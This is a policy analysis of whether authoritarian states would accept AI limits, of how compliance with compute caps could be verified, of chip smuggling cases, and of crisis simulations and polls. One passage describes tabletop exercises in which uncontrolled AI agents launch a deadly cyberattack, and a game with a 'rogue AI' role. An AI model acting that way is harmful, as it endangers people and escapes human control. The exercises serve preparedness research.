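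In June the IAEA's board demanded that Iran open its nuclear sites. Iran's mission in Vienna asked how anyone could trust an agency "instrumentalised by warmongers" that had not even expressed concern about the attacks, according to Dawn's *Iran vows to protect 'inalienable rights' of pursuing nuclear activities* (2026). Eghtesad Online's *Iran, China, Russia Reject Western Resolution at IAEA Board Meeting* (2026) reports that China and Russia also opposed the resolution.

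An AI inspector would probably need to know where a country's data centres are, how many chips they hold and what they are running. An enemy of Iran could use the same information to choose targets. Any government that had just been bombed might refuse to provide it, though refusing would also suit a government with something to hide, as Iran had when it built enrichment plants in secret at Natanz and Fordow.

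Iran has named some conditions. Dehghani said transparency can be useful as part of genuine disarmament but must "apply equally to all States". He also demanded access to technology. Equal transparency would be very hard to arrange, because Israel and the United States would have to make their own military AI transparent too.

Iran may be more flexible about autonomous weapons. It abstained again on the UN resolution in October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. But a few weeks later in Geneva, it was among the states that supported a new protocol or were open to one, according to Antena 3. Russia was already blocking the protocol, so Iran could take that position with little risk of having to follow the new rules.

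### India

India objects to agreements that permanently divide countries into haves and have-nots, and its standard example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In October 2025, India told the UN that calls for it to join the treaty conflicted with the principle that states are free to choose which treaties they accept (India, 2025).

India's diplomats make a milder form of this argument about AI. At the June 2026 talks in Geneva, Ambassador Charanjeet Singh said new rules must not entrench existing technological divides and should ensure "equitable access", NDTV reported. He also wanted rules on autonomous weapons to respect national jurisdictions and "operational realities".

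India might see a cap on training as another Non-Proliferation Treaty if the United States and China could keep their most powerful models while others could not build their own. It would have less reason to object to a cap that applied equally to everyone and came with access to existing models.

At home, India mostly prefers voluntary guidelines. The AI Governance Guidelines that its technology ministry published in November 2025 recommend against a separate AI law for now. They rely on existing laws, voluntary commitments and a database of AI incidents, and one of their seven principles is "innovation over restraint". India has been stricter about content. In February 2026 it required labels on AI-generated media and gave platforms three hours to remove unlawful material after an official order.

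India took the same approach when it hosted the February 2026 summit, the first in the series held in a developing country. The first meeting was called the AI Safety Summit, but India named its own the AI Impact Summit. One of its seven working groups dealt with safe and trusted AI, while others covered topics such as economic development, science and wider access to AI resources. Hosting gave India a chance to make access the main topic, and because the summit's declaration was voluntary, Indian developers remained free to catch up.

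India's caution about military limits has more to do with its neighbours. Its soldiers fought a deadly border clash with China in 2020. In May 2025 it fought Pakistan for four days, and both sides made heavy use of drones. India (2025) explained its abstention on the ban on anti-personnel mines by citing the defence needs of countries with long borders. Autonomous weapons could appeal to India for the same reason, since they can watch a remote border with fewer soldiers.

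India also does not want limits that apply only to itself and Pakistan. In November 2026 India and Israel were the only states to vote against a resolution by Pakistan and Belarus on regional arms control, according to ETV Bharat's *India, Israel Vote Against UNGA Draft On Regional Conventional Arms Control* (2026). The Indian delegate objected to the assumption that states' security concerns "politely stop at their regional borders". He did not name China, but a limit that covered only South Asia would not cover China's forces.

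India has moved further on AI than Russia or Iran. It voted against the resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 and abstained in 2024 (India 2024). In November 2025 it voted in favour and thanked the sponsors for trying to accommodate its concerns. It did not say what the sponsors had changed. It stressed that the CCW's experts decide by consensus and had not settled whether their work would lead to a binding treaty. V-Dem classified India as an electoral autocracy throughout this period, so a change of regime type cannot explain the shift.

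India also voted for that year's resolution on military AI, but it abstained on two paragraphs because it does not accept that human rights law creates obligations in armed conflict (India, 2025). Russia also wants to keep human rights law out of the talks. Human rights law can require investigations into killings that humanitarian law might permit, so it would give outsiders more grounds to question what an army does.

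India has set no terms for a binding limit on AI, but its position on weapons in space suggests what they might be. India says it is committed to a binding treaty on space weapons that is "universally acceptable, verifiable and multilaterally negotiated". A deal between the United States and China alone would not be multilaterally negotiated.

### How much authoritarian rule explains

The reasons these governments give, and a few that their circumstances suggest, depend on authoritarian rule to different degrees:

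| Reason for resisting | State | Dependence on authoritarian rule |
|---|---|---|
| Rules would protect the leaders' advantage | Russia, Iran, India | Low: any state that is behind could say this |
| Each state should control its own weapons and companies | Russia, India in part | Low: the United States also resists outside control |
| The weapons are useful in a war or against hostile neighbours | Russia, Iran, India | Low |
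| Inspectors could help an attacker | Iran | Low after an attack, higher if rulers fear their own people |
| Human rights law should not apply | Russia, India | Moderate |
| Disclosure should be voluntary and campaigners should have little influence | Russia | High |

The last row is the best evidence for the claim that authoritarian governments resist transparency because they fear exposure. Russia wants any role for non-governmental groups to be advisory and "depoliticized", and says that outsiders should not help ensure that private companies follow international law. This position is consistent with Russia's restrictions on independent reporting on its war. It goes beyond any military need for secrecy, because letting campaigners speak at a conference does not reveal how a drone works.

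Even so, democracies sometimes behave similarly. Klare reports that Russia attended the June talks on military AI and the United States did not. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) lists the United States, Israel, Iran and Russia as the states that asked for votes on the military AI resolution. In Geneva, Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea argued for a non-binding agreement on autonomous weapons, according to Antena 3. All five are developing weapons that use AI.

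Authoritarian rule may therefore add to Russia's and Iran's resistance without being the main cause. If Russia became a democracy tomorrow, it would still be behind in AI and might still be at war. But it would probably find it harder to hide what its weapons do, and might have less reason to try.

### What a US-China agreement would need from them

The United States and China can run a channel for incident warnings without other countries, and for now they could also cap the training of frontier models on their own. Russia and Iran would struggle to exceed the cap even if they rejected it, because neither can easily get enough advanced chips.

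India would matter more, because it is becoming a major site for data centres. In late 2025 Google announced plans to invest $15 billion in an AI hub in Visakhapatnam, and Microsoft announced $17.5 billion for India. The United States could apply a cap to American companies wherever they train their models, but checking on data centres in India would probably require the Indian government's help. The agreement would not cover Indian companies unless India joined.

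As training methods improved, reaching a given level of ability would take less compute, and more countries could train the models that the cap was meant to prevent. An agreement between two states would then cover less and less of the danger.

Limits on military AI would depend on Russia, Iran and India much sooner. Russia has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals, so a rule that kept AI out of nuclear command would be of limited use unless Russia accepted it. The United States would be reluctant to give up autonomous weapons that Russia was using in Europe. China would be similarly reluctant if India kept such weapons, and so would India if China or Pakistan did. Iran's refusal would matter most to its neighbours and to American forces in the region.

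The United States and China could try restricting chip sales to the other countries instead of seeking their consent. This might work for some years, but it would confirm the complaint about monopoly that Iran makes openly and India makes more politely. It would also give both countries a stronger reason to develop their own supply. After India's nuclear explosion in 1974, supplier countries tightened their controls on nuclear exports, but India continued its work and tested weapons in 1998.

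## Whether compliance with an AI agreement could be checked

David Sacks objected to a slowdown on the grounds that the United States could neither trust China nor verify what it did. Whether he is right depends on what an agreement would limit. Researchers have mostly studied caps on training, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can count.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, written for MIRI, an institute that wants a halt to work on superintelligence, Scher and Thiergart (2024) review possible verification methods. They assume a hard case, in which a state is ready to spend billions of dollars on cheating. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write that inspectors have to confirm that declared data centres are doing what their owners claim and make sure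 that nobody is running undeclared ones.

### How large a secret project would be

Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in China's draft export controls, and a state wants to complete one secretly in 90 days. Its chips must together perform about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. Nvidia's widely used H100 achieves roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ in practice, so the state needs about 32,000 chips of that speed. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, they draw about 45 megawatts (MW), as much as a small city.

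A project of that size is hard to hide, but the state has ways to shrink it:

| Project | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations in 90 days | 32,000 | 45 MW |
| The same run, split between seven sites | 4,600 per site | 6 MW per site |
| The same run, spread over a year | 7,900 | 11 MW |
| The same result in 90 days, with algorithms three times as efficient | 11,000 | 15 MW |
| The same result in 90 days, with algorithms nine times as efficient | 3,600 | 5 MW |

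Better algorithms also make the cap outdated. With algorithms three times as efficient, the state would need only 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations, which the treaty would allow. If the parties lowered the cap to keep up, inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller projects.

### Finding the chips

The most basic method is a register of AI chips. Owners report how many chips they have and where, and a regulator updates the register whenever a chip is transferred to a new owner. This shows how much computing power a state has, but not how the state uses it. Scher and Thiergart think governments could set up a register in less than a year.

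New chips would be fairly easy to track, because fewer than twenty factories make the most advanced ones and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest circuits. China also makes AI chips, so it would have to let monitors into its factories.

Chips already sold are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that researchers could link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect further work to trace many of the rest but to leave about a million unaccounted for, enough for about thirty clusters like the one in the example.

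Once chips are on a register, inspectors can check a sample. If a state registered a million chips and then secretly moved 32,000 of them, an inspector who asked to see 100 at random would have about a 96% chance of picking at least one that was missing. A missing chip might only have broken, so inspectors would need to investigate. Sampling also can't reveal chips that nobody registered.

Governments can use satellites to look for the buildings that house AI chips. This requires no permission from the country being observed, and it reveals little beyond what is already visible from above. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* shows how much outsiders can learn from satellite images, regulatory filings and a model of the cooling equipment. It estimates that one Google site in Nebraska has the computing power of 199,000 H100 chips and 237 MW of electrical capacity for its computers.

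Smaller data centres are harder to tell apart from ordinary buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which image-recognition software identified every data centre above 10 MW but missed all four below that size. At about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100 chips, a site needs cooling towers or large chillers that are unusual for a building of its size. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

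These figures are for sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think a state could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though sites near the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. The 32,000-chip project falls within the range. They also point out that the 10 MW figure comes from a single public study, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

Searching a whole country for data centres is also harder than recognising one in a photograph. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI said that it may miss obscure sites even in the United States and that many data centres are smaller than 100 MW.

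Electricity records can help inspectors find data centres, which use a lot of power day and night, although smelters and cryptocurrency mines do too. Inspectors would also need the local utility to provide honest records. In a country where the government controls the utility, those records would come from the government suspected of cheating.

Timing a chip's replies could also help to prove where it is, though only roughly. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server times the reply. A signal travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means that the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. A cheat can delay the reply but can't make it arrive faster than light allows.

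Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rate this method as highly effective and think exporters could introduce it in about a year. Scher and Thiergart are less optimistic because they are considering a government, while Avellar and Grunewald are mostly concerned with smugglers. A government might extract a chip's secret key and have another machine answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart expect chips that could resist such an attack to take at least two more years.

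Physical inspection is possible now. Inspectors can visit a data centre, compare serial numbers with the register, and leave cameras and seals to show whether anyone moves the chips. Inspectors also learn the site's layout and the type of equipment, which a government may consider secret. Avellar and Grunewald rate visits as highly effective but too expensive for routine use. Video tours are cheaper, but the host could stage them or fake the footage with AI.

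### Checking what the chips are doing

Finding every data centre would not be enough to check compliance. A 45 MW project would use less than a fifth of the power available at Google's Omaha site, so a state could run one inside a large declared centre without anyone noticing from outside.

Some of the hardware needed to check compliance is already in AI chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a RAND finding that H100s have counters for operations, memory use and power. According to the paper, chips that stop at a set number of operations still need research. The existing counters are only as trustworthy as the chip's defences against tampering.

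Baker and colleagues describe two alternatives that inspectors could attach to existing chips. One is a device that intercepts the data passing between chips and compares it with what the owner says the chips are doing. The other is a set of sensors that measure power use and similar signals. Both would have to analyse their data without exposing the owner's code or model. Nobody has yet built a complete system and tested it against a state determined to evade it.

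Inspectors could also check training records. The developer would log each job and save copies of the model as training proceeds. Inspectors would rerun a few randomly chosen stretches of training to see whether they get the same results. They would then add up the compute used in the verified jobs and work out how much of the developer's compute is left unexplained.

The records have to be fairly complete. A centre with 100,000 of the example's chips could perform about 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, so inspectors would have to account for at least 68% of its capacity to rule out a secret run of 10²⁶ operations. Over a year, the figure rises to 92%, because even a small unexplained share adds up.

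Checking a job by rerunning it requires more disclosure than the other methods, because it can't be done without the code, the data and the model. Both sides would have to trust a computing centre not to leak them, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

They see more promise in slowing the connections between chips. A group of 128 chips, for instance, could have fast links to each other but only a slow link to the outside. The slow link would be enough for answering users' questions, but not for joining other groups efficiently in a large training run. Inspectors would need physical access but would never see the code. However, researchers keep finding ways to train models over slow connections, which weakens this approach.

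People can reveal violations that technical monitoring misses. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews need no new technology, and Baker and colleagues consider them among the methods closest to ready. Their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Suppose, for illustration, that 200 people knew and each had a 0.5% chance of telling inspectors. The chance that at least one would tell them would be 63%. If fear of punishment cut each person's chance to 0.1%, that figure would fall to 18%. Interviews can also expose secrets that have nothing to do with the treaty.

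Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually check compliance in six largely independent ways, using features built into chips, the two kinds of attached device, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. A cheat would then have to defeat all six. They found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but that falls far short of having a device that both Chinese and American engineers have tried to break.

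### What chip smuggling has shown

American export controls are the closest thing to a real test of whether compliance could be checked, and smugglers have often evaded them. In October 2026 US prosecutors charged Greg Lui, the owner of a California computer company, with smuggling servers worth more than $300 million to China in 2023 and 2024. He allegedly used false paperwork and shipped the servers through Malaysia and Singapore, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*. The Justice Department says the buyers included the Chinese government, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*.

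Prosecutors say one order of 27 servers with H100 chips cost about $7.6 million. Such servers usually hold eight chips each, which works out to about $35,000 per chip. At that price, $300 million would buy roughly 8,500 chips, about a quarter of the cluster in the example. The arrest also came about two years after most of the alleged shipments, long after a 90-day training run would have ended.

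A criminal case shows how a cheat might deceive inspectors. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro in a case involving billions of dollars' worth of chips. One of them, a co-founder, has pleaded not guilty. Avellar and Grunewald recount the allegation that, before inspectors arrived, the group shipped the real servers to China and put out dummies with copied labels and serial numbers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Inspectors could have detected the dummies by switching the machines on.

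Other gaps are legal. Nvidia and the server makers are not liable for what happens after a distributor resells their chips, unless they knew that the buyer planned to divert them. They must investigate warning signs, but Dent's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (2026) reports that US officials have found gaps in Nvidia's checks. Chips can also reach Chinese companies without leaving the United States. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) says a CBS News investigation found that Chinese-owned firms in the United States had obtained advanced chips and leased or sold some of them to companies in Southeast Asia. A location check would not have flagged the chips while they were still in the United States, because it doesn't show who is using them.

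These cases support Dodge and Hochberg's warning that hardware gets past controls. But the controls that failed relied mainly on paperwork and occasional visits by an agency with a small budget and outdated technology. Chips did not have to report their location. *5G CATS* (2026), which proposes locating chips through mobile networks, explains that Nvidia's monitoring service is optional for its customers and that a bill, the Chip Security Act, would make location checks compulsory. The smuggling is therefore stronger evidence that weak checks fail than that strong ones would.

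A treaty with China would also commit it to help trace chips. China now has no duty to enforce American export controls, and it gains from the chips smuggled in. But if it signed intending to cheat, inspectors would face a government with far more money and control over territory than any smuggler.

The US government has made compliance harder to check. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its advanced H200 chips to China. On the same day the Justice Department revealed that it had exposed a smuggling network, according to The Wire China's *Chasing the Chip Smugglers* (2026). Legal sales leave better records than smuggling, but they add to the stock of chips that a future treaty would have to monitor.

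### Which limits could inspectors check?

Dodge and Hochberg argue that inspectors can't check AI because software leaves nothing to count. They are right about finished models. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that the weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. If a state promised to delete a dangerous model, nobody could prove that it had kept no copy.

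The argument that AI is as easy to hide as a file on a portable drive fails for large training runs, at least for now, because they need chips, electricity and cooling.

This makes some demanding limits easier to check than some modest ones. Inspectors could verify a complete halt by having a state switch off its AI chips and checking that they stayed off. A cap is harder to verify because inspectors must tell permitted work from forbidden work. The Shenzhen understanding on human control of military decisions is harder still, since the relevant software could run on a few chips in a command post. With published safety tests, a state would also have to prove that the model it tested was the one it later used. Secure chips might provide that proof, but researchers still disagree about what the tests can establish.

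### Accepting the limit but refusing the inspectors

A cap at 10²⁶ operations would still leave Chinese developers room to grow, but inspection could expose China's military secrets. Chips in a military data centre may be running weapons research, and Barnett expects states to resist opening such places or their secret research programmes to inspectors, even if they are doing nothing forbidden there.

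An authoritarian government has further reasons for concern, since the same data centres might run its censorship and surveillance systems. A whistleblower programme would also give its citizens a protected way to report officials to foreigners, which could alarm a ruling party more than a visit to count chips. Such a programme would be a bigger change for an autocracy than for a democracy, where people can already speak to journalists more freely.

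Democracies also have secrets to protect. The most valuable American models belong to private companies, which would not want Chinese inspectors rerunning their training jobs. The United States cited company secrets when it rejected inspections for biological weapons in 2001.

Some designs would reveal less to inspectors. Timing a chip's replies gives only its rough location, and if connections between groups of chips are kept slow, inspectors don't need to see any code. Scher and Thiergart also describe a small secure processor that would sit beside each AI chip inside a sealed case. It could compare the chip's memory with the declared job and report only whether they matched. They think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years, then add it to existing chips. For sensitive military sites, Barnett suggests replacing full visits with satellite images, sales records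 and studies of the power supply, though these would give weaker assurance.

China would still have to trust the equipment. Many of the chips it wants come from American companies, and it might suspect that a monitoring device contained a backdoor for American spies. It would be more suspicious if the device could also disable the chip, as 5G CATS proposes for chips that leave their authorised area. Baker and colleagues suggest that several parties should have to approve any such action. The Chinese and American governments would probably also want to examine the design and test random samples.

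None of this guarantees that an autocracy would agree. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of their nuclear forces, as Barnett points out, but they had lived with the danger of nuclear war for decades. He thinks today's leaders are unlikely to accept equivalent inspections for AI unless they come to see them as the only way to avoid a catastrophe.

### Why waiting could make checks harder

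Barnett, who also works at MIRI, argues that by the time governments want to restrain AI, they may no longer be able to. His main reason is that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls each year, by a factor of 3 to 60 according to estimates he cites. At the slow end of that range, the power needed for the 45 MW project would fall to 10 MW, the size at which satellites start to miss data centres, in about 16 months. At the fast end, it would take four to five months.

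Checking compliance is also getting harder because more chips are spreading to more countries, and a government that expected a treaty might stockpile some in advance. Once someone had trained a dangerous model, inspectors would have to monitor every small cluster that could run it, which might be impossible if the developer had published the weights.

Barnett rates how easily governments could reverse each of these changes. He considers better algorithms and the release of dangerous models almost impossible to undo, but thinks a state could reverse its refusal to be inspected. China's leaders could change their minds after a serious accident, but if democracies had sped up AI development because they expected China to refuse checks, those checks might by then be useless.

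He recommends that governments start tracking chips, develop monitoring devices and keep chipmaking concentrated in a few places. The first two would also help enforce export controls, so they would be useful even without a treaty. Keeping chipmaking concentrated would be more divisive, given Iran's and India's complaints about access to technology.

Barnett's case is weakest on timing. He admits that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, and estimates that range from 3 to 60 imply very different deadlines. Inspectors' methods may improve as well. If algorithms keep getting better, a cap could last only if governments also restricted research that makes training more efficient. Checking that would mean interviewing scientists and inspecting secret laboratories, which an authoritarian state would probably find harder to accept than a count of its chips.

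## What simulation exercises, opinion surveys and forecasts add

No government has yet had to decide whether to halt its most powerful AI models during a crisis. Researchers have asked experts to act out such decisions, and pollsters have asked the public what it would support. The results are much more useful for understanding American advisers and voters than for understanding China's leaders, because most of the people who play those leaders in the exercises are Westerners guessing what Beijing would do.

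### Exercises in which nobody plays China

RAND, an American research organisation that often advises the US government, runs the "Day After" exercises. In each one, ten to sixteen people spend two hours on an imaginary crisis involving AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Girven, who works on the series, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, totalling more than 1,400 player hours. He describes the aim as "not prediction but preparedness". RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* puts the total number of simulations in the hundreds.

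One scenario, Two Moonshots, begins with intelligence reports that China has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within twelve months. An American company then claims to have reached it already and asks the US government for help. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs. Players who worried most about falling behind wanted to hinder China or speed up American development, while those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China.

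This roughly matches the models of rivalry, in which restraint becomes attractive only when the shared danger looks large compared with the prize. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage also favoured more aggressive action. But the scenario assumes that China is racing, so it can't show whether China would race.

In the same series, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. A cyberattack on vehicles, drones, and water and power systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who launched it. The players, acting as senior officials who advise the US president, considered the attack an act of war if China was responsible, and wanted to get ahead of any Chinese move elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work quickly with China to lock down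 networks. They thought it would be very hard to do both, so their advice depended on identifying the attacker.

In the second round, the organisers tell the players that uncontrolled AI agents launched the attack. Real officials might have to act without that certainty. The US-China incident channel could help in such a crisis, but only if each government believed what the other told it.

The players' willingness to cooperate is some evidence that American officials would approach Beijing after a serious accident, but not of how Beijing would respond. These exercises have no Chinese side to bargain with, so players cannot reach an agreement, and the results cannot be used to estimate how often they would.

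The groups also differed widely in experience. Of the 50 players in the four runs, 17 were current or former US officials and the rest were analysts. In one run, all eleven players had government experience, while in another, nine of the twelve were junior analysts.

RAND has since simulated other crises and other governments. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran ten exercises with 119 participants on the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on three exercises in which senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France acted as cabinet ministers after criminals had used a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks. The European exercises show how other democracies might react, but they leave the same gap about China.

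### Games with a Chinese side

In the strategy game Intelligence Rising, players act for the United States, China and leading technology companies over several rounds. Its facilitators had overseen 43 games by 2024. They noticed that players often made international agreements and that those agreements often came under strain, but this observation does not give a success rate.

Players can make some moves in secret, so the strength of an agreement depends on how well the others can detect a breach. Cybersecurity matters too, probably because a team that can steal a rival's work has less need to do its own.

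In one game, the United States led an effort to stop advanced AI development through an international agreement. The single player representing China had played before. He spent heavily on secret moves from the start and built up a powerful advantage in cyber operations. He may have done so only because he knew from experience that secret moves worked under the rules, so a sceptic who sees this as confirmation of how China would behave could be mistaken.

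The AI Futures Project, an American group that forecasts AI development, runs crisis games. About 25 of them informed its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, in which AI surpasses humans within a few years. *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes a game with about a dozen players. The roles included a US president, a chief of staff, a single representative for everyone working on AI safety, and a rogue AI, played by the author.

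The starting assumptions can decide whether such a game ends in an agreement. In one version, US leaders are far more competent and more worried about AI than the organisers expect real ones to be, and they lead an international agreement to pause. Because the scenario assumes this agreement, it is not evidence that real governments would reach one, but the game can still show what might go wrong afterwards.

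One participant in a crisis game thought China had played too timidly and might win next time by pressing for a deal early. Dodge and Hochberg expect something similar from the real China. Players get their ideas about China from much the same books and news reports as everyone else in this debate. If they expect China to cheat, they will probably have it cheat in the game, and the result will look like independent evidence for what they already believed.

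Role-play can nevertheless predict real decisions better than some other methods. In 2002 the forecasting researcher Kesten Green compared several methods on six real conflicts whose outcomes the participants did not know. People who played the opposing sides predicted the actual decision 64% of the time. Game theorists were right 37% of the time, and people who gave their opinion 28%. This is a reason to trust games in which somebody plays China more than games in which nobody does. But Green's players chose from a short list of possible decisions and had a description of each side's position, whereas the real aims of China's leaders are the main thing in dispute here.

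The small number of runs is another problem. Suppose players reached a lasting agreement in all ten runs of a game. If the true rate were only 74%, that result would still occur about one time in twenty. Ten runs with similar players and the same facilitators also provide less evidence than ten independent runs would.

### American opinion on racing and slowing down

In June 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran an early experiment on the idea of an AI arms race. They told American adults that a race with China was beginning. Some then read a short article that urged the United States to stay ahead, warned of a catastrophic war, or appealed to a common humanity. Everyone then rated the policies of investing more in military AI and of cooperating with China even if that meant giving up some American advantages.

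On average, respondents to Zhang and Dafoe's survey weakly agreed with both military investment in AI and cooperation on it. The article each person read beforehand made little difference, except that the one warning about war reduced support for military investment. Zhang and Dafoe assigned the articles at random, so they could attribute that drop to the warning. But they measured it straight after people had read a single article, and voters in a real political dispute hear opposing arguments for months. Views on the two policies were almost unrelated, so a poll about only one of them would have been misleading.

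Later surveys found plenty of support for caution. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) compared the views of American voters and AI experts. Both groups preferred international oversight to control by governments or companies alone, and the voters wanted slower development than the experts did.

The wording of that survey shows how hard it is to ask about rivalry neutrally. One question was how likely it was that a lead in AI would produce a global balance of power favouring authoritarianism. The next was how much "losing an AI race" would matter, which assumes there is a race. Another pair of questions covered the danger of an arms race leading to war between the United States and China. A respondent could rate both dangers highly without revealing which risk they would rather take.

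*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) found that in 2023, 63% of Americans supported a ban on AI smarter than humans. The same research included a question about regulation that slows AI development, but the question did not mention China.

Other pollsters have asked more directly about the trade-off. In June 2024 the AI Policy Institute, an American group that favours stricter rules, gave voters two options. Half wanted the United States to use its lead to stop any country from building very powerful AI, through safety restrictions and testing, while 23% wanted it to build such AI as fast as possible to outpace China. In 2025 Gallup found that 80% of Americans would keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred the fastest possible development.

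These results are weak evidence of support for the United States slowing down alone. The first option in the institute's poll would have restrained China as well, and Gallup did not say how much slower development would be or whether China would catch up. A pollster could test this better by telling people that China had refused a limit and then asking whether the United States should accept it anyway.

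American policy has moved against these majorities, perhaps because few people choose a president on the basis of AI policy. The United States voted against all three UN texts on military AI in 2025, and Trump rejected a slowdown in 2026. Opinion polls have been a poor guide to what a government does even when voters can remove it, and there is even less reason to expect them to predict what an authoritarian government will do.

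### Opinion in China

Wang cites a 47-country survey by the accounting firm KPMG in which 69% of respondents in China said that AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% in the United States. She warns against taking the Chinese figure at face value because the state censors criticism of its AI policy.

Censorship can distort a survey because people may hide what they think, or may sincerely hold a favourable view because they have seen little criticism. Researchers can partly measure how much people hide by using a list experiment, in which respondents see a list of statements and report only how many they agree with. Half of them, chosen at random, see one extra, sensitive statement, and the difference between the two groups' averages is an estimate of the share of people who agree with it. Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg used this method in China and found that direct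 questions overstated support for the government by about 25 percentage points.

If Chinese respondents had exaggerated their optimism about AI by as much, the true figure would be about 44%, still higher than the American figure. The exaggeration is probably smaller, since praising AI is less of a test of loyalty than praising the government. But a list experiment cannot correct for the second effect, because it only measures opinions people already have.

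People can also be optimistic about AI and still support limits on it. In April 2023, after an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, a Beijing research centre led by Yi Zeng surveyed 566 people in China. Only about 27% supported the pause, but roughly nine in ten wanted compulsory safety and governance rules for large models used in services. The sample was small and did not represent the whole population. Still, the Chinese government has since taken a similar approach, regulating AI services without capping what developers may build.

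Some of China's leading scientists want to go further. In March 2024, Andrew Yao and several Chinese colleagues joined Western researchers in Beijing in calling for red lines, including a ban on AI that copies or improves itself without human approval. Their statement shows that prominent experts in China can publicly support strict limits, but not how many of their colleagues agree, since it includes only those who chose to sign.

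For *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people about military AI in January 2026, in China, Taiwan, the United States and six European countries. One possibility the study considers is that people judge military AI mainly by their attitude to AI in general. If that is true in China, the optimism that KPMG measured would extend to weapons, and the government could expect little public pressure to accept limits on them.

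### What a forecast of agreement would have to specify

People who follow the talks between the United States and China tend to give forecasts in words rather than numbers. When Chris McGuire said that the September results might be close to the most that relations would allow, he gave neither a probability nor a date, so nobody can score his judgement later.

Detailed scenarios are sometimes mistaken for forecasts too. On a Lawfare podcast, Daniel Kokotajlo discussed "AI 2040", a plan by the AI Futures Project, which he runs. The plan recommends ways to delay superintelligence and imagines the United States and China both holding back. To find the policy's weak points, he and his co-authors write out how it might work in practice. This can expose a missing step, such as who would check the data centres, but it doesn't make the agreement more likely.

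A useful forecast would estimate the chance of signing separately from the chance of compliance. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that the two countries will sign a cap on training by 2030, and a 60% chance that both will keep to it if they do. The chance that they will both sign a cap and keep to it is then 24%. Sacks would put the chance of signing near zero, while Dodge and Hochberg would put only the chance of compliance that low. A single probability of "agreement" would not show this difference.

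A useful forecast would also have to name the limit. Anyone who predicted in August 2026 that the United States and China would reach some agreement on AI by the end of the year was right within weeks, when the two governments announced their dialogue and incident channel, even though neither had agreed to slow AI development.

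## How the expected refusal is used to argue for closed and faster AI at home

Politicians and company leaders draw two conclusions from the belief that China would refuse limits on AI: a democracy should not slow or regulate its own developers, and it should not share its models, research or chips. Dodge and Hochberg hold both views, but neither follows from the other. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, cites competition with China and wants American companies to move fast and publish their models. Amodei also cites it, but he wants them to slow down somewhat and keep their best models closed.

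### The case against slowing down

At the Paris summit in February 2025, JD Vance told other governments that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it for military, surveillance and propaganda purposes. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, quotes this in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) alongside Vance's warning that excessive regulation could kill the industry. Abiri calls the policy behind such speeches the "Regulation Sacrifice", in which a country gives up safety oversight in the hope of winning a race.

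Companies made similar arguments when the US government asked for ideas for its AI plan in March 2025. OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". Google said policy decisions would determine the outcome of a global competition.

The argument soon reached Congress. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, and supporters of the ban said that the United States would otherwise lose to China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Lautier reports in *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA* that in December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked David Sacks to prepare a single federal law to replace them. Some of these state laws have little to do with the speed of AI development. California's, for example, requires developers to report serious incidents, which should not delay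 a training run by much.

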